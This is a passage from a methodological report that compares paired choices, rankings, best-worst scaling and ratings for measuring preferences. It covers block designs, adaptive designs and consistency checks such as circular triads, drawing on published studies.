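| Rankings of six | 22% | 25% |

Robinson and colleagues call the first test a test of transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A contradiction could mean that a person's preferences are circular, that she made a slip, or that she changed her mind, and the test can't be used to distinguish these explanations. The 13% for paired choices must mostly reflect slips or changes of mind, because those people answered the same question twice.

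That repetition also gave the paired group an advantage, because they saw the same question again and may have remembered their answers, while the others switched from ranking to choosing. In the second test, everyone faced a new question, and the gap between paired choices and rankings of four shrank from nine percentage points to three, which could be due to chance. A pair taken from a ranking is probably a little less reliable than a direct choice, but a ranking of four gives six pairs.

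Leaving out everyone who failed either test hardly changed the estimates. This is only mildly reassuring, because each person took each test once and many careless respondents would have passed by luck.

Rankings are also biased by the candidates' starting order, which these tests do not measure. When people dragged candidates into order, the candidates that started lower on the screen tended to stay lower. In rankings of six, the candidate that started last finished 0.7 places lower on average than the one that started first. Paired choices showed no significant effect of this kind. Randomizing the starting order removes this bias from a group's average but not from one person's ranking.

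Robinson and colleagues recommend having people rank four options in most studies, arguing that this captures much of the gain in precision while keeping the task manageable. None of the 20 estimated effects differed significantly between paired choices and rankings of four, while two did between paired choices and rankings of six. Answers from the group that ranked four also best predicted votes for one deliberately difficult candidate, with an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for rankings of six and 0.45 for pairs.

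The evidence against ranking six options at a time is weak. About one comparison in 20 would show a significant difference by chance alone, the rate of contradictions hardly rose between four and six options, and rankings of six gave the most precision per minute. The advantage in prediction also disappeared when Robinson and colleagues used a simpler model, which scored about 0.61 for all three groups. Four looks like a sensible, cautious choice for familiar things such as candidates. For abstract options such as budgets, even three were slow to rank, and Robinson and colleagues advise running a small pilot first.

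### When paired comparisons fail

Paired comparisons did much worse in a study of electoral districts. Many American states require districts to be "compact", to stop politicians from drawing contorted boundaries that favour their party, but few define the word. In *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness If You Only Know It*, Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021) tested whether people share an idea of what it means by asking 40 online workers which district was more compact in each of 20 pairs. On average, two workers gave the same answer only 54% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. When the workers repeated the task two weeks later, they gave the same answer as before 65% of the time.

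Kaufman and colleagues then asked other people to rank 100 districts, including the 40 from the paired questions, and looked at how these rankings ordered the same 20 pairs. Agreement between people rose to 75%, and people's agreement with themselves after two weeks rose to 88%.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that separate questions let people change their criterion as they go. Someone might judge one pair by how round the districts are and the next by how long and thin they are. Sorting the whole set encourages people to stick to one idea of compactness. Kaufman and colleagues also think people find ranking more engaging than a long series of paired questions.

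Ranking took far more effort than the paired comparisons. According to the article's *Supplementary Appendix* (2020), ranking 100 districts took 45 to 90 minutes, much longer than anyone would spend on 20 paired questions, and people who study the shapes for an hour may judge them better. The two tasks also had different respondents. In one version of the ranking instructions, respondents read that they would do better the closer they came to other people's rankings. This could raise agreement, although Kaufman and colleagues found no such effect among those who already knew about districts.

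Most people ranked a shorter list, of 20 districts, in 7 to 10 minutes. Dividing that time among the 190 possible pairs gives two or three seconds each, but this exaggerates the speed of ranking because many of those pairs would be redundant. By the method used earlier in this report, a ranking of 20 items is worth about 33 separate paired comparisons, or one every 13 to 18 seconds. People took about as long to choose between two candidates in the first of Robinson and colleagues' experiments.

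Paired choices also seem to have been less reliable in the district study, where people repeated only 65% of their judgments, than in the candidate study, where they repeated 87% of their choices. One reason is the delay, which was two weeks for the districts but fell within one survey session for the candidates. Another is that voters usually know what they want from a candidate, such as the right party, while few people already have a standard for the shape of a district. Ranking may help most when people have to work out their criterion as they answer.

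### Ranking ten values or choosing the best and worst

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, studied ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power. They chose values because these usually change over years, so a different answer a few minutes later is probably an error. One group of 101 people ranked all ten values twice. A second group of 100 answered a set of 11 best-worst questions twice, and a third group of 148 did each task once. Each best-worst question showed five or six values, and across the set every value appeared six times and every pair three times.

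Liang and colleagues compared the first and second answers by turning the best-worst scores into an order and calculating Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical lists and −1 for lists in reverse order.

| Wording of the values | Ranking twice | Best-worst twice | One of each |
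|---|---|---|---|
| Same both times | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Changed | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| All respondents | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In the first row, people who ranked twice kept about 78% of the pairs in the same order. The middle of the list was the least stable. Among everyone who ranked twice, the value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last.

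The second row covers people who saw a value's name on one occasion and examples of it on the other, such as "benevolence" and then "helpful, honest, forgiving". This change in wording reduced agreement more than the choice of format did. Researchers may therefore gain more from improving the wording than from replacing a ranking with best-worst questions.

Liang and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling is more reliable than ranking. It was more reliable in their study, but the people who used it also did more work. By the earlier calculation, 11 best-worst answers of this size are worth about 35 paired comparisons, while one ranking of ten items is worth 14. The best-worst study took 8.6 minutes on average, and the ranking study took 4.6.

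If the rankers had used the additional time to rank the values almost twice as often, and the analyst had averaged the results, we estimate that tau would have risen from 0.55 to roughly 0.65. That would have closed more than a third of the gap with best-worst scaling. This estimate uses a standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test, and assumes that people's errors were independent from one ranking to the next.

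Ties probably account for more of it. Best-worst scores allowed ties, and the ten values had only about seven different scores on average, while rankers had to put all ten in order. A person might be completely consistent about six values and indifferent among the other four. If her best-worst scores tie those four both times, tau is 1, because the version Liang and colleagues used adjusts for ties. If she has to rank them and orders the four at random, tau averages 0.87. This is a real advantage of best-worst scaling for people who are indifferent, but a ranking task that accepted ties might share it.

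The order of items on the screen could also have favoured best-worst scaling. Liang and colleagues shuffled the list for each ranking, but kept the values in the same order within each best-worst question. Anyone who tended to pick items near the top would therefore have made the same best-worst choices twice and appeared consistent, while their rankings would have changed with the order of the list and made them appear inconsistent.

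The third group's results are another reason for caution. With unchanged wording, their rankings matched their best-worst answers (0.75) better than the first group's two rankings matched each other (0.55). If 0.55 and 0.82 were typical of the two methods, we would expect rankings and best-worst answers to match at about 0.65. The people who ranked twice may have been unusually inconsistent, or the allowance for ties may have raised the other figures.

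The study therefore shows that 11 best-worst questions give a more repeatable order than one ranking of ten items, but not that they are more reliable for the time they take. A fairer test would give both groups the same time, let both express ties and shuffle the items in both tasks.

*Empirical Investigation of Ranking vs Best–Worst Scaling Generated Preferences for Attributes* (2020) compared two formats that both produced a complete order of aspects of quality of life, so the amount of information was equal. One used repeated best-worst questions, and the other asked for the best, then the second best, and so on. People under 65 were similarly consistent in both formats, but those aged 65 and over were less consistent when ranking. This fits the idea that best-worst questions are easier, though Huls and colleagues' taxpayers, who had only three options, found ranking easiest.

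Two formats can each give consistent results and still disagree with each other. In Liang and colleagues' study, the average results from both formats put the same five values at the top, in the same order, and the same two at the bottom. But they note that when Lagerkvist compared the methods in 2013 on what consumers want from beef labels, the results did not match.

### Best-worst questions against ratings

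The best-known study comparing best-worst choices with ratings is *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Kiritchenko and Mohammad took the best-worst judgments of words and phrases described earlier and also collected 20 ratings of each term on a scale from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They used about 64,000 answers for each method.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each set of answers in half, scored the terms from each half and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only three answers per term in each half to reach 0.95, while ratings needed ten.

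However, a best-worst answer takes more work than a rating, because the respondent reads four terms and makes two choices. For each term, three best-worst answers require 12 readings and six choices, while ten ratings require ten of each. Whether best-worst answers save time depends on how long reading and choosing each take, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the effort.

The advantage was much larger for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation between halves was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Correlations tend to be lower among items with similar scores, but that applies to both methods. When individual raters saw a term again, a few minutes to a few days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points.

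*You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on automating judgments about language data, cites this result in favour of best-worst scaling, along with the guideline that 1.5 to 2 best-worst questions per item are enough for reliable scores. But the result concerns group averages for words, and ratings can perform better in other settings. In Robinson and colleagues' second experiment, 0-to-100 ratings of candidates gave similar estimates to the choices and rankings, with standard errors of about the same size. The same people provided both kinds of answer, so ranking the candidates may have led them to rate more carefully. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think ratings are always the weaker method.

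### Best-worst questions against choice experiments

Comparisons with ordinary choice experiments are better evidence of whether the results agree than of how reliable they are. *Best-worst scaling vs discrete choice experiments* used both methods to find out how much weight people in England give to different outcomes of social care. After rescaling to remove differences in how random the answers were, the weights followed similar patterns, and most did not differ significantly. That supports using either method to find out which outcomes matter most. It is weaker evidence that the weights are the same, since a study can easily miss a modest difference.

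### What each study held equal

None of these studies compared two formats over the same number of minutes, so their results address slightly different questions. Researchers who want group averages for familiar options have good reason to try rankings of about four options. Best-worst questions are the safer choice for getting a stable order of ten items from each person, if people can spend twice as long. Paired choices remain a reasonable default when options are abstract or when each answer has to be usable by itself.

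| Study | Format and task | Average or typical time | Reliability | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, second experiment | Four paired choices | 3.6 minutes | 87% same answer when a pair returned alone | Number of questions |
| | Four rankings of four | 7.1 minutes | 78% | |
| | Four rankings of six | 10.4 minutes | 78% | |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 20 paired comparisons | — | 65% same answer after two weeks | The 20 pairs checked |
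| | One ranking of 100 | 45–90 minutes | 88% | |
| Liang and colleagues, same wording | Ranking of ten, done twice | 4.6 minutes | Tau of 0.55 | The ten values |
| | 11 best-worst questions, done twice | 8.6 minutes | Tau of 0.82 | |
| *Empirical Investigation of Ranking vs Best–Worst Scaling Generated Preferences for Attributes* | Ranking from the top, or repeated best and worst | — | Similar under 65; ranking less consistent from 65 | A complete order from each person |
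| *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* | Ratings from −4 to 4 | — | Correlation of 0.95 between halves | Number of answers |
| | Best-worst choices among four | — | Correlation of 0.98 between halves | |

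## How should items be divided among questions and respondents?

Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. People in Robinson and colleagues' first experiment took 18 seconds to choose between two candidates, and at that rate one person would need over six hours to compare every pair. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* covers 50 items with 50 best-worst questions instead, but according to *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, each respondent typically answers only eight to fifteen questions, with four or five items in each. Researchers therefore split the items into choice sets and divide the sets among respondents. The group of sets that one person answers is called a block.

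*A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) describes a survey about the graphs in a statistics program. The survey had 120 choice sets, and each person answered 15, so eight people covered the whole design once. For every eight respondents, the researchers shuffled the sets into eight new blocks of 15. If they had kept the same blocks, a difference between two blocks could have come from either the questions or the people who answered them.

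### Balanced designs

A balanced incomplete block design is the standard way to keep simple best-minus-worst counts fair. It places v items in b choice sets of k items each, so that every item appears r times and every pair of items appears together λ times. A "block" is a choice set, so the "11 blocks of five outcomes" in *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension* are 11 questions.

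Two equations must hold:

b × k = v × r

λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

The first equation comes from counting all the places in the questionnaire in two ways. The second comes from doing the same for the items that appear alongside A. A appears in r sets, with k − 1 other items each time, and it must appear with each of the other v − 1 items λ times, so r(k − 1) = λ(v − 1).

Seven items fit into seven sets of three:

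ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

A appears three times, with B and C, then D and E, then F and G, so it is shown with each of the other six items once. B appears with A and C, D and F, and E and G. The same holds for the remaining items, so r = 3, λ = 1 and the second equation becomes 1 × 6 = 3 × 2. With best-worst choices, these seven questions give exactly one comparison for each of the 21 pairs.

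Such designs exist only for some numbers of items. With eight items in sets of three, the equations require r to be a multiple of both 7 and 3, so each item must appear at least 21 times. That takes 56 questions, one for every possible set of three. With nine items, 12 questions are enough. The equations can also hold when no design exists, as with 36 items in 42 sets of six, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

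Researchers can avoid this by mixing set sizes. Balancing ten items takes at least 15 sets of six or 18 sets of five, but Liang and colleagues balanced ten life values in 11 questions by using sets of both sizes.

Splitting a balanced design among people can undo the balance. Suppose Ana answers ABC, ADE and AFG, and Ben answers the other four sets. Ben never sees A, so everything we learn about A comes from Ana. Shuffling the sets for each new group of respondents spreads this problem evenly across the items.

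### Linking every item to the others

Items can share a scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. Suppose half the questions show A, B and C and the other half show D, E and F. We could add ten to the utilities of D, E and F without changing any prediction, so we can't learn from the answers whether D is better than A. A design is called connected if such a chain links every pair of items.

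One extra question that compares C with D would connect this design, but only weakly. If 100 people answer it and split about evenly, the standard error of the gap between C and D is 0.2. Every comparison between the two groups then has at least that much error, however many answers we collect within each group.

For *Taboo language across the globe*, Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) collected best-worst judgments of swear words in 13 languages. The mildest word on a list of terrible insults would score close to zero, so the researchers added ordinary words to each list, which gave the scores within each language a more sensible range. Nobody compared an Italian word with a Thai one, though, so a score of 0.9 for offensiveness still doesn't mean the same thing in both languages.

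A connected design can still fail to give finite utilities, because whether they are finite also depends on the answers. Lester Ford published the condition for the Bradley-Terry model in 1957: for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once.

Suppose people compare four items as follows:

- A beats B in 6 out of 10 comparisons.
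- C beats D in 7 out of 10.
- B beats C in all 10.

Suppose a chain of comparisons links items A, B, C and D, but neither A nor B has ever lost to C or D, and B has beaten C in all ten of their comparisons. The chance of ten straight wins is 62% if B's utility is 3 higher than C's, and 94% if it is 5 higher. Because this chance keeps rising as the gap grows, the estimated gap is infinite, as it is for an item that is best every time. If C won an eleventh comparison, the estimated gap would be 2.3.

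A perfectly consistent person's answers always fail Ford's condition. If Ana's choices in all seven sets follow alphabetical order, nothing ever beats A. We learn her order but not the distances between her utilities, so any distances we report must come from other people's answers or from an assumption in the model.

### When there are too many items for one person

With 60 items in sets of four, a person would need 45 questions to see each item three times. *Sparse, Express, Bandit, Relevant Items, Tournament, Augmented, and Anchored MaxDiff* (Orme, 2019) describes two ways to shorten the task. In a Sparse design, each person sees every item about once, while in an Express design, each person sees each item in a random subset two or three times.

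| Design for 60 items | Questions per person | Items each person sees | Times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 60 | 3 |
| Sparse | 15 | 60 | 1 |
| Express | 15 | 30 | 2 |

The Sparse design has a serious weakness at the individual level. Because no item appears twice, nothing links Ana's 15 sets of four. If she picks A as the best of one set and F as the best of another, her answers can't show which of the two she prefers. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation uses other people's choices to estimate these missing comparisons.

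The Express design links more of Ana's answers, but we learn nothing directly about the 30 items she didn't see, so the model has to estimate her preferences for them from other people's answers. A researcher can check how carefully she answered by measuring how well one set of utilities fits her repeated judgments. Under the Sparse design she can't contradict herself, so the main check is whether she agrees with the group, which can make someone with unusual tastes look careless.

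Chrzan and Peitz (2019), in *Best-Worst Scaling with many items*, tested which design better recovers individual utilities. They collected enough answers from each person to compare a full design with a shortened one. Sparse designs came closer to the full design than Express designs did. Orme, whose company sells software for these designs, also reports that Express does slightly worse in various tests. Some evidence from each person about every item therefore seems more useful than better evidence about half of them.

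The Sparse design should also have a small advantage for group averages. With 300 respondents, each item appears 300 times under either design, but under Sparse 300 people each see it once, while under Express about 150 people each see it twice. When tastes differ, a second answer from the same person gives less information about the group than an answer from someone new.

A third approach is to first ask people which items are relevant to them and mostly leave out the rest. Orme notes that the analyst must then decide whether to treat an omitted item as missing or give it a very low utility. A low utility is reasonable if the person called the item irrelevant because it was unimportant to them, but not if they didn't understand it.

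For lists of hundreds of items, researchers usually balance only how often each item appears, not how often each pair appears together. In the largest of Sulpizio and colleagues' lists, 378 words each appeared in 30 different sets of six. That took 1,890 questions for each quality, such as offensiveness, divided into 42 sessions of up to 15 minutes. Each word appeared with at most 150 of the other 377. Showing every pair together at least once would have taken at least 4,751 questions.

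Software by Geoff Hollis, one of the study's co-authors, arranged the sets so that, where possible, no two words appeared together more than once. This way, each word is compared with more of the other words. The words it is compared with still differ from those for other words, and the researchers scored the answers with Value Learning rather than simple counts.

They used sets of six because Hollis had found in a separate study that this size gave the best combination of data quality and efficiency. For ordinary choice experiments, Großmann, Graßhoff and Schwabe, in *A catalogue of designs for partial profiles in paired comparison experiments*, cite results showing that sets of three or four were often much more efficient than pairs, while larger sets added little further efficiency. They point out that these results do not account for the mental effort of comparing more options.

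By the method used earlier in this report, a best-worst choice among six similar items gives as much information as 3.3 paired comparisons, versus 2.8 for a choice among four. Using six items therefore gives 15% more information but requires 50% more reading. That may be worthwhile for single words, which people read at a glance, but probably not for long policy descriptions or chatbot responses.

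### Choosing sets for their information

When items have known features, researchers can choose the sets that will teach them most about those features. The usual method is D-optimal design. For paired comparisons, it chooses the questions that maximize the determinant of the information matrix M:

M = sum over all questions of p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

Here z lists the differences in features between the two options, and p is the probability that people choose the first. A larger determinant means a smaller region of uncertainty around the estimates taken together.

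Suppose we want to know how much people value length and sources in an AI system's responses, and we can ask four questions. If the options in each question are evenly matched, p(1 − p) is the same for every question and we can ignore it.

| What differs between the two responses | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Length in all four questions | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Length in three, sources in one | 3 × 1 = 3 |
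| Length in two, sources in two | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Both in all four, with sources in the longer response twice and in the shorter one twice | 4 × 4 = 16 |

We learn nothing about sources from the first design. The last is best because every question provides information about both features. But if the longer response had sources all four times, we couldn't tell whether people liked the length or the sources, and the determinant would be zero.

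In theory, then, questions should vary everything at once. Kessels and colleagues accept this for people who weigh all the features, but they worry about those who don't. Someone who always picks the cheapest product will answer every question by price if price always varies. Holding price constant in some questions forces that person to consider the other features. (Louviere doubts that long lists of features overwhelm people, since shoppers manage in the cereal aisle.)

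The software survey therefore varied only three of seven display features in each question. The seven-item design above could do this if its letters stood for features. Each feature would vary in three questions, and each pair would vary together in one. But the researchers wanted 120 questions, and three features per question makes 360 places, which can't be divided equally among seven features. They used D-optimal design to choose which features to vary because it produces a balanced design when one exists and otherwise comes as close as possible.

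The formula is also circular, because p depends on the utilities the study is supposed to measure. A comparison between A and E, which A wins five times in six, carries only 56% as much information as an evenly matched one. Some designers assume all utilities are equal, and others use a single best guess. Kessels and colleagues average over a range of plausible utilities, which protects the design against one bad guess.

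### Picking a few items out of many

With longer lists, the difficulty is the number of possible sets. A hundred items form about 17 trillion sets of ten. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, developed a method for choosing which K items out of N people should rank. They give each possible set S a probability π(S) of appearing in a question, and look for the probabilities that maximize

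log det [ sum over all sets S of π(S) × A(S) A(S)ᵀ ]

The matrix A(S) contains the differences in features for every pair in the set. At each step, the algorithm finds the set that would add the most information, raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the others. To save time, it checks only a random sample of sets, up to 100,000 in one experiment. It also calculates the uncertainty for each pair only once, which takes 4,950 calculations for 100 items, then adds up the values for the pairs in each set.

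Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method on answers to search queries and other questions. In simulations with noisy rankings, it ordered the answers more accurately than choosing sets at random, and on one dataset it needed about a tenth as many rankings. It was also more accurate when the feedback came from existing rankings in two of the datasets. Those rankings contained no random error, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with live respondents.

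The method fixes its probabilities before anyone answers, so early mistakes can't misdirect it. But it depends on the features, which in these tests came from a language model's numerical summary of each text. If people care about accuracy and the summary mostly captures the topic, the method may favor uninformative sets. Good features can also link items nobody compares directly, such as responses to different requests in AI training data.

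### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

An adaptive design uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Teachers and examiners use one version to grade students' work, pairing pieces that seem about equally good. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Alastair Pollitt, the leading advocate of this version, claimed that it reaches the same reliability with fewer judgments than random pairing.

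Other versions concentrate on the top of the list. Orme describes a "tournament" that drops the items a respondent picks as worst and keeps comparing the winners. A "bandit" design shows each new respondent more of the items that earlier respondents liked. He reports that the bandit design can be two to four times as efficient as Sparse or Express designs at finding the few most popular items. *Baby Bear* (2024) found that one adaptive method, repeated rounds of best-worst questions, gave robust rankings but was too expensive for large tasks.

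*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) works out how to divide comparisons when the goal is to identify the top k items. If we want the top five out of 100, any wrong answer reverses at least one of the 475 pairs made up of a top-five item and one of the other 95. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which of these reversals is hardest to rule out and chooses comparisons accordingly. They prove that it needs the fewest comparisons possible in the limit as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. This doesn't guarantee that it is the best method for a small study.

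The danger is that the first answers, which are the least reliable, decide what happens next. Suppose an item would win 70% of its comparisons, and a rule drops every item that doesn't win more than half. The rule would wrongly drop this item 5% of the time after 20 comparisons but 35% of the time after four, and no later answer could correct the mistake.

Lombardo, Boiardi and colleagues (2020), in *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models*, describe the same trade-off. Their method runs in rounds and keeps the top half of the items each time. They simulated 39,000 paired comparisons among 990 items over seven rounds. Items kept through the final round appeared 140 times, while those dropped after the first round appeared 20 times. An equal division would have given each item about 79 appearances.

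With one set of simulated utilities, the adaptive method raised a correlation that gives extra weight to the top ranks from 0.78 to 0.95. The ordinary rank correlation, which treats all ranks alike, hardly changed, moving from 0.81 to 0.80. An adaptive design like this is useful for choosing a winner but offers little for ranking all the items. The analyst must also adjust for the stronger competition in later rounds, as Lombardo and colleagues do by rescaling the scores. Otherwise, the best items will seem to get worse.

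Because people differ, later respondents may rarely see an item that early respondents disliked, even if many of them would have ranked it first. Lombardo and colleagues update what they show only between rounds, partly so that the fastest voters don't determine what everyone else sees. The bandit design uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible utility for each item and favours the items with the highest draws. An item with few answers has a wide range of plausible utilities, so it may still be shown after early respondents dislike it. Researchers can further reduce the risk by reserving some questions for randomly chosen sets throughout the study, though this makes the study somewhat less efficient.

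## How does blocking limit checks of consistency?

Blocking shortens the survey for each respondent but leaves them fewer chances to contradict themselves. Data without contradictions may come from careful respondents, or from blocks in which a contradiction was impossible. The loss is easiest to measure against an unblocked design, in which each respondent compares every pair of items.

### Counting circles

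Suppose Ana compares every pair of seven responses, A to G, which takes 21 questions. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three responses form a circular triad, and no ranking agrees with all three answers.

Seven items form 35 triads, but there is no need to check them one by one. In a triad without a circle, exactly one item beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An item with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so

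circular triads = 35 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items

If Ana is perfectly consistent, the items have 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The sum is 35, and there are no circles. If every item wins three times, the sum is 21 and there are 14 circles, the most that seven items allow. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistence:

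coefficient = 1 − (circular triads / maximum possible)

For an odd number of items n, the maximum number of circles is (n³ − n)/24. The coefficient is 1 for someone with no circles and 0 for someone with the maximum.

Someone who flips a coin for every pair will score 0.375 on average, not 0. The three comparisons in a triad have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circles, so the 35 triads will contain 35/4 = 8.75 circles on average. Only about one in 416 such attempts will produce no circles. Analysts often use a chi-square approximation to test whether a person did better than chance, but R Documentation's *circular*, the help page for a program that counts circles, warns that the approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items. With seven, it is safer to simulate random answers and compare the person's score with theirs.

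The coefficient falls much more after some slips than others. If Ana's true order is alphabetical and she accidentally picks G over A, she creates five circles, one with each item in between, and her coefficient falls to 0.64. If she instead picks B over A, she creates none, because her answers fit a ranking with B first.

Random errors can produce a circle, so a circle doesn't prove that someone's preferences are circular either. If three items have strengths of 5, 3 and 1, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will give a circle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who chooses by flipping a coin.

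### Consistency imposed by the format

If Ana ranks the seven responses instead, her coefficient is always 1, even if she shuffles them without reading. A single best-worst choice can't contain a circle either, since it puts one item above all the others and one below them. Both formats guarantee consistency, so it isn't evidence that Ana judged the responses carefully.

In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) tested people's consistency by asking overlapping questions. In a national survey of Americans in October 2006, respondents saw all ten possible sets of three from five values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality) and named the most and least important in each. Each of the ten pairs of values appeared in three sets, and Jacoby took the value that ranked higher in at least two of them as the person's dominant choice.

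Of the 812 people who answered every question, 70% had no circles in their dominant choices. Nobody made the same choice all three times on all ten pairs. The most common number of fully consistent pairs was six, while random answers would give 2.5 on average. Answers were more consistent in a similar survey in 2005, where 88% of people had no circles in their dominant choices and 13% were consistent on all ten pairs.

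After the November election, 652 of the respondents ranked the same five values. A ranking cannot contain circles, but many of these rankings disagreed with the person's earlier choices, which the rankings alone would not have revealed. Jacoby calculated a rank correlation between each person's ranking and their earlier choices. The median was 0.70, but 12% of people had a negative correlation, and six people almost reversed their earlier order. Jacoby thinks measurement error is a more likely cause than real changes of mind.

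### What a block can reveal

The balanced design described earlier covers seven items in seven sets of three:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

Suppose one person ranks the items in each of the seven sets. She judges each of the 21 pairs once, as she would with separate paired comparisons. But seven of the 35 triads are the sets themselves, and her judgments within a ranked set can't be circular. They can be circular in any of the other 28 triads, where each pair comes from a different set. In the triad ABD, for example, she compares A with B in set ABC, A with D in ADE, and B with D in BDF.

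The benchmark for random answers also changes. Someone who ranks every set at random will produce 28/4 = 7 circles on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5 if we still divide by 14. They will produce no circles once in 56 times instead of once in 416.

If each person answers only some of the sets, the number of testable triads falls quickly:

| Sets one person answers | Triads that could be circular |
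|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 7 | 28 |

Any two sets in this design share exactly one item. Three sets can test a triad only if each pair of sets shares a different item, as in ABC, ADE and BDF, which share A, B and D. If Ana answers ABC, ADE and AFG, the only shared item is A, so her answers can't be circular. Ben, who answers the remaining four sets, can be circular on four triads. Any other division into three sets and four also makes four triads testable in total, so 24 of the 28 triads go untested within a person.

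One testable triad is also a weak test, because a person who answers at random passes it 75% of the time, and one who follows the model with strengths of 5, 3 and 1 passes 84% of the time. The design doesn't repeat any pair, so we can't check whether people give the same answer twice, even if they complete all seven sets.

Psychologists who developed these designs in the 1950s and 1960s avoided the problem by giving every set to every person. Gulliksen and Tucker (1961), in *A General Procedure for Obtaining Paired Comparisons from Multiple Rank Orders*, proposed ranked sets because long series of paired comparisons tired people. The program in their earlier report, *An IBM 650 Program For Paired Comparisons From Balanced Incomplete Blocks* (1959), handled 31 objects in 31 sets of six and counted each person's circular triads, taking 35 seconds of computer time per person. In that design,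 3,875 of the 4,495 triads (86%) are testable because they span three sets.

Gulliksen and Gulliksen (1964), in *An IBM 7090-94 Program to Analyze Paired Comparisons Type Data*, extended the method to thirteen designs, ranging from seven items in seven sets of three to 81 items in 90 sets of nine. Ranking sets removes few consistency checks. Most of the loss comes from dividing the sets among people.

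### Circles between people

After blocking, an analyst can still look for circles in the pooled answers, but a circle there may have nothing to do with inconsistency. Suppose Ana answers ABC and puts A above B, Ben answers BDF and puts B above D, and Cora answers ADE and puts D above A. Together they form a circle, yet each could have a perfectly consistent order:

| Person | Order of A, B and D |
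|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, D |
| Ben | B, D, A |
| Cora | D, A, B |

More data would not remove this cycle. If all three answered every question, two would still prefer A to B, two would prefer B to D and two would prefer D to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described how majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual voter's preferences do.

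Pooling can also hide circles in individual preferences. If one person prefers A to B, B to D and D to A, and another has the reverse circle, every pair ends in a tie and the pooled data show no circle. A consistent group order therefore doesn't show that the individuals were consistent.

Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, argues that such problems arise because each pair is treated as a separate task, whose aim can conflict with the aim of the whole. He traces Arrow's theorem to the same source. (The theorem states that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.)

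The standard test for ranked sets, which James Durbin published in 1951, illustrates the ambiguity. According to NIST's *Durbin Test*, the analyst adds up each item's ranks and tests whether the totals differ more than they would by chance. If everyone ranks every item, it becomes the common Friedman test. Alvo and Cabilio (1991) show in *On the Balanced Incomplete Block Design for Rankings* that Durbin's statistic belongs to a family based on distances between incomplete rankings. They define these distances using the full rankings compatible with each incomplete one.

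In the seven-set design, an item's rank in a set is 3 minus the number of items it beats there, so the rank totals contain the same information as the numbers of wins. With one ranking of each set, it follows that

Durbin statistic = 12 × coefficient of consistence

A high value means that Ana was consistent if she ranked all seven sets, or that seven people agreed with one another if each ranked one set. In the second case, a low value could mean carelessness or disagreement, and the calculation can't distinguish them.

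### Two blocked designs

For their study of obesity policies, Huls and colleagues divided 256 choice sets into 16 blocks of 16. They randomly assigned people to blocks, so about 60 people in each of the three format groups answered each block. This design is a sound way to estimate average preferences because any differences between the people in different blocks are due to chance.

It is less useful for finding circles. Every set included the option of doing nothing new, so a block is like Ana's three sets, which had only A in common. Unless a policy also appears in more than one set in the block, a respondent's choices can't form a circle, even over 16 questions.

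However, the policies' features allow a different check. Suppose someone chooses a sugar tax that costs $240 and lowers obesity to 31% over doing nothing. In another set, she chooses doing nothing over a sugar tax that costs $120 and lowers obesity to 28%. The second tax is cheaper and more effective, so her answers conflict even though the two taxes never appeared together. Such checks may be possible even if nobody planned them. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, by Johnson, Yang and Reed, collected test results from 55 health data sets and found that analysts could run several checks on most of them, including data sets without purpose-built tests.

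Shorter blocks leave even fewer answers from each person for checking consistency. In *Blocking best-worst design theoretically sound?*, a post on an online forum about choice experiments, R asked about an example in the textbook *Applied Choice Analysis* that divides 136 best-worst sets into 34 blocks, so that each person answers only four sets. R wondered how the design could be justified in theory, and suggested that people with a long list should first pick a shortlist of fewer than ten items and then answer every question about those.

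John, a moderator who had worked on a related study, replied that researchers sometimes use best-worst questions to shorten a list before a choice experiment, but that the textbook's example was meant to measure attitudes and didn't need this step. He also doubted that people choose the same way in both tasks. He didn't address the blocking.

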